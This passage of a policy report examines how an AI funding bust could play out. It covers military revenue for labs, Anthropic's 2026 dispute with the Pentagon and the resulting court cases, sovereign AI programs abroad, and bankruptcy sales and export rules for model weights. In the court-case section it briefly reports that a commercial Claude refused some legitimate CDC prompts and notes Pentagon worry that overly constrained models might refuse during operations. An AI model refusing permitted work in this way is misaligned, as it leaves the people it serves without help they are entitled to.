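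The contracts would also have to bring in more than the $45 billion that OpenAI burns, because serving the military costs money. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, OpenAI would need about $53 billion a year in new military revenue, or nearly $18,000 for each of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million employees. Spending on that scale would be a subsidy to keep the lab going.

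The government could afford $53 billion, which is about 5% of a defense budget of roughly $1 trillion. But Congress would have to move the money from something else, and AI models are a small part of what the military buys. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other vehicles. That amount is slightly less than OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

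Intelligence agencies keep many of their contracts secret, so the real total is higher than the known awards, but it is very unlikely to be enough to replace private money. The US government asked for roughly $115 billion for all intelligence work in fiscal 2026, including satellites and staff, and covering OpenAI's cash burn alone would take almost 40% of that.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

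Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. Its terms for military users always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon accepted these terms for well over a year.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

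The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses.

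In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's usage limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

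Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Nvidia is a military supplier, so a literal reading of his order would have cut Anthropic off from Nvidia's chips, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

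The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It shut Anthropic out of sensitive military systems, including as a subcontractor, but did not stop contractors from using Claude for other work. Talks continued, and on March 4 the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic sued on March 9. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so the company filed one case in San Francisco, which it won, and another in Washington, which it lost.

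In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on a military system, contrary to Michael's warning that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

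The Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might stop working during an operation. Lin's finding does not fully answer this concern, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic stepping in. Similarly, in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

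The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

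### Could a lab short of cash have held out?

Anthropic could afford to refuse. Weeks before the designation, it had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, according to Kalkine. The dispute may also have attracted some customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order, Lightsource reports.

Losing the Pentagon's contract would have been trivial for Anthropic, but it also sells to companies that work for the military. It told the court that the full measures could cost it half or more of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to make the damage sound large. Still, if contractors' business was worth billions, the Pentagon could threaten far more revenue than it paid Anthropic directly. Anthropic could have survived a loss of $3 billion, which would have been less than a tenth of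 its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

Anthropic's cash would have helped much less if Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company had stayed in force as he first announced it. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power but also sell to the military, and a lab cannot train models without suppliers, however much money it has. Lin blocked the ban after four weeks, so it is unknown how long Anthropic could have lasted under it.

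A lab in OpenAI's position in late 2026 would find it much harder to refuse, mainly because of its investors. Worried investors contacted Anthropic after the designation. If a lab was already struggling to raise money, investors with similar worries might wait for the courts to rule before investing. Lin's final ruling came five and a half months after Anthropic sued, and at OpenAI's 2026 spending rate, the full $20 billion it is trying to raise would last slightly less than that. An early court order might save such a lab, but the lab could not count on one. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, but the same risk could bankrupt a lab without cash.

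So a lab that badly needed money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. But a lab can have other reasons to accept them. OpenAI made its deal in February, when it could still raise money easily. Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns.

### What would change if the military were the main customer

A lab that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would find it very costly to refuse a contract term. The Pentagon would lose less, because it could go to another lab. Under Hegseth's January order, the lab would have to allow any lawful military use. The Washington ruling strengthens the Pentagon's position. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, argues that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk, which leaves contractors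 less certain whether their own conduct counts.

The lab would also learn less about how people use its models from classified work. Anthropic's safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two bans and had to rely on the contract. If most of a lab's work were like this, its staff would learn about many failures and misuses only if the government told them.

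The government can already influence when labs release models, as it did in June 2026, when an order forced Anthropic to withdraw its best ones. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the order could have a "chilling effect" on research. A lab with many commercial customers loses sales when it delays a model, so it has more reason to resist delays than a lab that depended on the military would. The military might also prefer to keep the best models to itself. This could keep dangerous abilities away from criminals for longer, but outsiders could do less testing, as with a classified public lab.

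On the other hand, the government can be a more demanding customer than most businesses. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The testers compare the model's answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and with human responses. This independent testing is an advantage, but the tests are meant to check whether a model does what the military needs, and a model that passes could be one that would still help with something catastrophic.

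The early microchip industry is the best precedent for this view. In 1962 the US military and NASA bought almost every integrated circuit made in the country, and their demands for reliability helped make chips good enough for civilian use. Total sales that year were only about $4 million, so the government could easily afford to be the main customer and the whole industry had to meet its standards. Today the government buys a tiny share of what frontier labs sell, and a lab can meet its requirements with a separate version, such as Claude Gov, without changing its commercial models.

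## Could Gulf, European or other national programs reach the frontier?

Many other governments have started sovereign AI programs, which aim to build or own nationally controlled AI models and computing capacity. A government can invest in Western labs, host data centers or develop models. Only developing models could put a country at the frontier, and most programs do much less of that than investing or hosting.

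Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. The chart covers only selected places, and "notable" includes models that were never near the frontier. The gap is even wider in computing power. In a chart by Poleg based on the same database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

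### What each program has

The Saudi figures below come from Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) and Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) figures come from The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Most of the other figures date from 2025 or early 2026.

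| Program | Money committed | Main computing capacity | Home-grown models | Dependence on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $30 billion for Stargate UAE, with partners | Stargate UAE, not yet running in mid-November 2026 | Falcon, K2 | Nvidia chips, OpenAI as tenant |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to $667 million in new loans, plus earlier state funding | 467 MW of data centers of all kinds | Allam | Nvidia chips, American customers |
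| European Union | €20 billion planned for very large AI sites, partly private | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 chips | Mistral's, from a private French company | Nvidia chips, American clouds |
| United Kingdom | About £2 billion | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips | None from the state | Nvidia chips, American clouds |
| Switzerland | 20 million francs, plus computer time | Alps, over 10,000 chips | Apertus | Nvidia chips |
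| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | About 38,000 subsidized chips | Sarvam's | Mostly Nvidia chips |
| Japan | About 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) planned over five years | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 chips | PLaMo | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for all AI work in 2026 | 13,000 chips bought in 2025 | K-EXAONE | Nvidia chips |

Governments have spent far less than they have promised. JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of running costs, and Isambard-AI cost £225 million. South Korea paid 1.46 trillion won, or about $1 billion, for its 13,000 chips. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The three government purchases together equal about one month of that spending.

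### Investing and hosting

Gulf states are already important investors in American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi state company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a role in an OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI has struggled to close its current round, so in a bust, Gulf money might do more to keep an American lab going than to create a rival. A minority shareholder does not normally get a lab's weights or learn how it trains its models.

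The UAE's main project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, which the country's national security adviser controls, leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia chips. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

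Saudi Arabia also builds largely for foreign customers. Humain plans to add 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The expansion totals about 27,000 chips (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Work has also begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026).

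The Saudis seem as worried about power as about chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that $373 million of the $667 million in new loans is for substations and power lines that could supply a gigawatt of computing, and $293 million is for chips at sites totaling 25 megawatts. The chip loan looks small, since Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE costs about $38 million per megawatt, including buildings, which would come to $950 million for 25 megawatts.

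The Baker Institute (2026) argues that Gulf states play a major role in AI and that the race is broader than the United States and China. This is true of investment and data centers, but much less true of frontier models. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) expects Gulf computing to follow American technology and add to American capacity, which fits the deals signed so far.

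### How one site compares with OpenAI

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s.

The OpenAI figure in the next table is the central estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Each of JUPITER's chips contains one H100-class processor.

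| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% |
| Stargate UAE, mid-November 2026 | 0 | 0% |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW, projected for December 2026 | 253,000 | 15% |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW, projected for January 2028 | 2,021,000 | 116% |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1.4% |

By 2028 the UAE site could have more computing power than OpenAI had two years earlier, but American labs are growing too. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its capacity also tripled, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would equal only 5% of OpenAI's new total. Anthropic expects to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Stargate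 UAE's full gigawatt would be about a tenth of Anthropic's 2027 capacity.

The projected dates may also be too early. Epoch AI based them on satellite images from November 2025, three months before the war with Iran began. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now want to spread the later phases across the country and put some facilities underground, although work on the first gigawatt is expected to continue.

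The first 200 megawatts would still be enough for a large training run. Assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the site could repeat xAI's Grok 4 run in about 57 days. JUPITER would need about 20 months, even if it ran nothing else. But OpenAI is expected to use the UAE site, so Emirati developers could do such a run there only if OpenAI gave up its capacity.

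### Why chips would not be enough

Switzerland's Apertus language model shows what a public program can do with a fairly large computer. Two universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025, with its weights, code and training data open to inspection. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so the run used roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, calculations.

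Apertus used about 50% more training compute than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out two months later and almost matched Grok 4. In its developers' own tests, Apertus was about level with a Meta model from July 2024. Part of the difference arose because the Swiss team left out data whose owners had objected and did not set out to beat commercial labs. Distillation may also have helped Moonshot. Even so, the Swiss team had enough compute for a much stronger model. It probably lacked experience, particularly with the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

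Other programs have filled this gap by starting from someone else's model. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 launched K2 Think, a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen, despite the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China. The university later trained a successor from scratch. South Korea is stricter, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its national model competition partly because Naver had reused a component of Qwen.

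### What a bust would change

A bust would make chips cheaper, leave data centers empty, and make laid-off researchers easier to hire. Abu Dhabi would be in the best position to take advantage. Its state funds manage well over $1 trillion, so they could pay for a new frontier lab or buy a failing one. If OpenAI stopped renting Stargate UAE, G42 would lose its main tenant there but would probably still own the chips.

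The US government would have a say in what happened next. Hancock reports that G42, the UAE's national champion, can buy advanced American chips without a license until 2027, and that it has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which could help it keep that access. Saudi Arabia does not yet have the same access.

Humain is also more exposed to a bust than one might expect of a state-owned company. The Saudi sovereign fund has told its companies to rely less on state money, according to an adviser Hancock quotes. Humain therefore wants to raise $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centers and to list its shares by 2029. A private bust could block both plans before Humain had built most of the 1.9 gigawatts it plans. Its customers are another weakness. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية,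 points out that Gulf projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI.

Gulf governments would lose money on their shares in AI companies, and on oil if the bust caused a recession. In 2008 the price of oil fell from more than $140 a barrel to less than $40 in about five months. Losses might also make their sovereign wealth funds more cautious. In November 2007 Abu Dhabi's largest fund put $7.5 billion into the American bank Citigroup, whose shares then lost more than 90% of their value.

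Europe would start from a small base. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the continent has about 5% of the world's AI compute and will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier. Its forecast of almost 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031 assumes that companies will build most of the data centers they have announced, which many would not do in a bust. Governments could take over half-finished sites with working power connections, but they would have to fund this during a downturn. Even without a bust, the British government canceled a planned £800 million supercomputer in 2024 to save money, then revived the project a year later.

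South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory used in AI chips, so a bust would hurt two companies whose taxes help pay for the country's national program.

### How these programs approach risk

The European Union imposes the most detailed legal duties on developers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

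These rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, so they would apply to American and Chinese labs as well as Mistral. But the compute threshold misses some strong models. Apertus is below it, and Epoch AI estimates that the much stronger Kimi K2 Thinking is too. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. The Act does not cover models made only for military or national security purposes, so it would not bind a European defense lab.

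South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires risk management for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and India chose voluntary guidelines. The UK has no general AI law, but its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, usually with the developers' agreement.

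The main document in the UAE is G42's own 2025 safety framework, which commits the company to test for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking and to add safeguards as those abilities grow. G42 can change the framework, and no Emirati regulator has a role like the European Commission's. Saudi Arabia's official AI principles deal more with fairness and privacy than with catastrophic risk.

### Who could lead, follow or adapt

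None of these programs could lead the frontier within the next two or three years if even one large American lab kept going. After a bust severe enough to stop Google as well, the UAE would have the best chance, because it has the money and could get the chips. It would still have to overtake the Chinese labs, and it would need hundreds of experienced researchers and continued American permission to buy chips.

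South Korea, France and the UAE could plausibly stay within a year of the frontier, especially if a bust slowed the leaders. All three have developers that can train large models from scratch. France's chances depend mostly on Mistral, which would need new funding while private investors were pulling back. The UK has many people with the necessary skills, but a large share work for Google DeepMind, and the country's public computers are far too small to train frontier models.

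Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, India and Japan would mostly adapt other developers' models or train smaller ones for their own languages. Japan could get closer to the frontier if it spent its trillion yen on a single project. Programs that adapt models need someone else to publish the weights, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. If American labs retreated, much of the world's sovereign AI would probably run on Chinese models. This would increase China's influence but wouldn't make any of the four countries a frontier developer.

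## Who could buy a failing lab or its model weights?

If an American lab ran out of money and the government did not rescue it, another American technology company would probably buy it. Those companies have the cash, and foreign buyers would have to get past security reviews and export controls. The sale would follow bankruptcy law, which does little to make a buyer keep the lab's safety promises.

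### Who gets paid first

A US company that cannot pay its debts can file for protection under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. Creditors then have to stop seizing its property while it reorganizes or sells its assets under a judge's supervision. The money is paid out roughly in this order.

| Order | Who gets paid | Examples at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders with collateral, up to its value | Anyone who lent against the lab's chips, code or weights |
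| 2 | Those who keep the company going in bankruptcy | Lawyers, current staff, cloud providers, emergency lenders |
| 3 | Workers and tax authorities, within limits | Staff with unpaid wages from before the filing |
| 4 | Creditors without collateral | Suppliers whose contracts the lab cancels, people suing it |
| 5 | Shareholders | Founders, venture funds, the public |

A lender with collateral can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. When Wiser Solutions, a retail-data company, went bankrupt, its lender Crestline opened the bidding with $90 million of debt, according to Bondoro's *Wiser Solutions*. A credit fund that had lent against a lab's models could acquire them this way, even if it didn't know how to manage them.

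A failing lab might have few chips to sell. Anthropic leases many of its Google chips from a separate company, and in bankruptcy it would have to keep paying rent or return the chips. Anyone who bought only the weights would need to find computing power elsewhere.

Some companies might also have a right to use a failing lab's models already. Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 under a 2025 agreement. Bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using technology even if the bankrupt owner cancels the license, so other bidders would probably pay less for models that Microsoft could also use.

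### The Character.AI auction

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It was never a frontier lab on the scale of OpenAI, but its case shows how a court handles a company whose main assets are AI models and users. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts Character.AI's assets and debts at $50 million to $100 million each. Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired its founders.

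In a court-supervised auction, the company usually finds an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. The judge approves the bidding rules, others can bid higher, and the judge hears objections before approving the sale. Disney made the opening bid for part of Character.AI's technology. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company incorporated one day earlier, opened the bidding for the app and its users' data at $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge accepted this bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

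Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that about $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The judge will consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete them around December 31, 80 days after it filed for bankruptcy.

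The two bids total about $52 million, less than 2% of what Google paid in 2024. Character.AI was unusually troubled, with lawsuits over harm to children and without its founders, so a frontier lab might keep more of its value. Disney's license is non-exclusive, so the app's new owner can use the same technology. A failing lab's creditors could likewise license one model to several companies, which would raise more money but leave more companies with copies to protect.

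### Would the buyer have to keep safety promises?

Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract for bidders, which transfers everything "as is". These protections would have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving the sale. The company says the deal excludes under-18 users' accounts. It also says in a blog post that the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but that statement would be hard to enforce.

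Personal data has some special protection in bankruptcy. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court must have an independent ombudsman review the sale. In the 2025 bankruptcy of Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company, the parties agreed to have one, according to an opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a nonprofit institute won the auction with a $305 million bid and agreed to new limits on using the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

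Bankruptcy law has no similar procedure for dangerous models. A lab's promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons is usually a company policy, which a buyer of the weights can drop. A buyer of the whole company could also change the policy, though the company's existing contracts would continue. General AI laws would still apply, but perhaps not all of them. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so it might not cover a firm that had only bought one.

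A judge could write safety conditions into the sale order if a government agency asked for them. Creditors would probably object to any condition that lowered the price. The Character.AI judge indicated in October that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, so an agency could not count on winning.

### What foreign buyers would face

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can examine any deal that would give a foreign buyer control of a US business, including a bankrupt one. Since 2018 it has also covered smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. The committee normally has up to 90 days to review a deal. Only the president can block it, and he has another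 15 days to decide.

A purely financial stake is easier to buy. The crypto exchange FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic when the lab was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). After FTX collapsed, its creditors wanted cash soon, and the managers of its bankruptcy sold most of those shares for $884 million. A fund linked to Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala bought the largest part, for nearly $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street paid almost $100 million, Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports. The shares carried no votes, so the fund gained no say over Anthropic. But the fund could wait for the shares to rise, and it got a bargain, since Anthropic was then worth about $18 billion, roughly one-eightieth of its price in November 2026.

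Buying control is harder, as the bankruptcy of the fiber-optic company Global Crossing showed. It listed $22 billion in assets when it filed in January 2002. That August, Hong Kong's Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore's state-owned Singapore Technologies Telemedia agreed to pay $250 million for a 61.5% stake. US officials worried about Hutchison's ties to Beijing, and Hutchison withdrew in April 2003. The Singaporean company bought the whole stake in December, after agreeing to put American citizens in charge of security and to let officials inspect the US operations center at 30 minutes' notice. A Gulf fund might be able to buy a lab on similar terms, with the weights kept on American servers and only approved staff given access to them.

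CFIUS has let a Chinese company buy a failed American technology firm. A123 Systems, a battery maker that had won a $249 million federal grant, filed for bankruptcy in October 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts company, outbid the American manufacturer Johnson Controls with an offer of about $257 million. An American company bought A123's military business for $2.25 million, and CFIUS approved Wanxiang's purchase of the rest in January 2013. A lab would be harder to divide because its military and commercial products depend on similar models. The US government has also become far more suspicious of Chinese investment since then, so it would almost certainly block a Chinese bid for OpenAI or Anthropic.

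Other governments also screen foreign buyers. France can block a foreign purchase of an AI company such as Mistral. Britain's law also covers technology sold separately from a company, and in 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensor designs to a Beijing firm.

### Export rules for weights and chips

The US export control list no longer includes model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced that rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026.

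The Commerce Department can still act against a single company by sending a letter that immediately requires an export license, without the usual public consultation, according to Lawfare. It sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter was lawful, because customers who use a hosted model receive only its answers, not the model itself. But it accepts that giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case for stopping a bankrupt lab from sending its weights to a foreign buyer.

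The case might not succeed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before claimed that a model itself was a controlled technology. Under the same rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so an American buyer might need licenses for some of its own engineers. Commerce took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on one of the company's two models.

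Such a letter could also help preserve safeguards after a sale. Commerce lifted the June restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A buyer that wanted foreign customers might have to satisfy Commerce in the same way, regardless of what the bankruptcy judge decided.

Chips from a failed lab or data center now face tighter rules than weights do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule of November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. The restriction also applies if a data center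 starts serving Chinese customers later, which makes it harder for Chinese labs to rent capacity that a bust leaves idle.

### How Qimonda's technology reached China

Qimonda, a German memory-chip maker, became insolvent in January 2009. Its patents went to its former parent, Infineon, and then to a Canadian-owned licensing company, which licensed them to the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2019. CXMT said it had also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and it used the designs as a starting point for its own chips.

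CXMT obtained Qimonda's technology without buying the company, so a review of takeovers would have missed the transfer. CFIUS likewise reviews purchases of businesses and may not cover a license for technology alone. At an AI lab, the equivalent material would be its training code and its records of which experiments failed. Export controls could cover some of this material, but officials would have to notice the sale and decide which files mattered.

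CXMT also needed large investments, factories and years of work before it could sell anything. The documents were still useful a decade after Qimonda failed because they taught engineers how to make memory chips. A lab's research records would probably stay useful longer than its models, although AI methods change faster than memory designs.

### Who would probably win

| Buyer | Ability to pay in a bust | Main obstacle |
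|---|---|---|
| US technology companies | High, from their older businesses | Antitrust law |
| Gulf funds | High, but lower if oil prices fall | CFIUS conditions on access to the models |
| Companies from allied countries | Mixed | Money, then CFIUS |
| Chinese companies | Enough for parts of a lab | CFIUS and export controls |

The two bids for Character.AI equal about 5% of its $1 billion valuation in 2023. At the same fraction of its latest valuation, OpenAI would sell for about $65 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each spend more than that a year on data centers and other equipment. Among companies in allied countries, Japan's SoftBank is an obvious candidate because it already owns a large share of OpenAI, but it borrowed heavily to invest and might be short of money itself.

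American cloud companies would have further advantages. They already run the labs' models on their servers, and they would lose a large customer if a lab closed. Antitrust officials might object if Google tried to buy OpenAI, its closest competitor in consumer AI. But they can allow a merger when the company being bought would otherwise fail and no other buyer would harm competition less. The standard waiting period is also shorter in bankruptcy, at 15 days instead of the usual 30.

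A failing American lab would therefore usually be bought by another American company. If Microsoft bought OpenAI and merged the two companies' research, the United States would have fewer frontier projects and China's share of the total would rise, but American companies would still own the strongest models. A Gulf purchase becomes more likely if the bust also makes American technology companies doubt that AI is worth the money.

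### How long the weights stay valuable

If a foreign buyer won an auction 50 days after a lab filed for bankruptcy, as quickly as Smirks and Pangs did, and then waited the full 105 days for a US security review, it would get the weights about five months after the filing. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier would have advanced by 6 points in that time. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public model in early December 2026, so by the time the weights arrived, the buyer might be able to download an equally good model for free. A delay as long as the 23 months Global Crossing's sale took would make most models obsolete, though it hardly mattered for undersea cables.

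A bust could make the weights become outdated more slowly by slowing everyone's progress. A lab might also own an unreleased model that was well ahead of any public one. An American buyer could get the weights within weeks, which gives it another advantage over foreign bidders.

A model's commercial value would probably fall faster than its potential for harm. A model that could help someone attack computer networks could still do so after customers had moved to a better one, although defenders would have had more time to prepare.

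A shrinking lab might lose its security staff just as bidders and their advisers ask to examine its technology. Creditors have a reason to pay to protect the newest model, since it would sell for less if it were stolen, but they have little reason to pay to guard old models that nobody wants to buy. A judge could require the lab to delete those old models or pay to protect them until a buyer took over. Bidders could test the newest model on the lab's own servers without receiving a copy.

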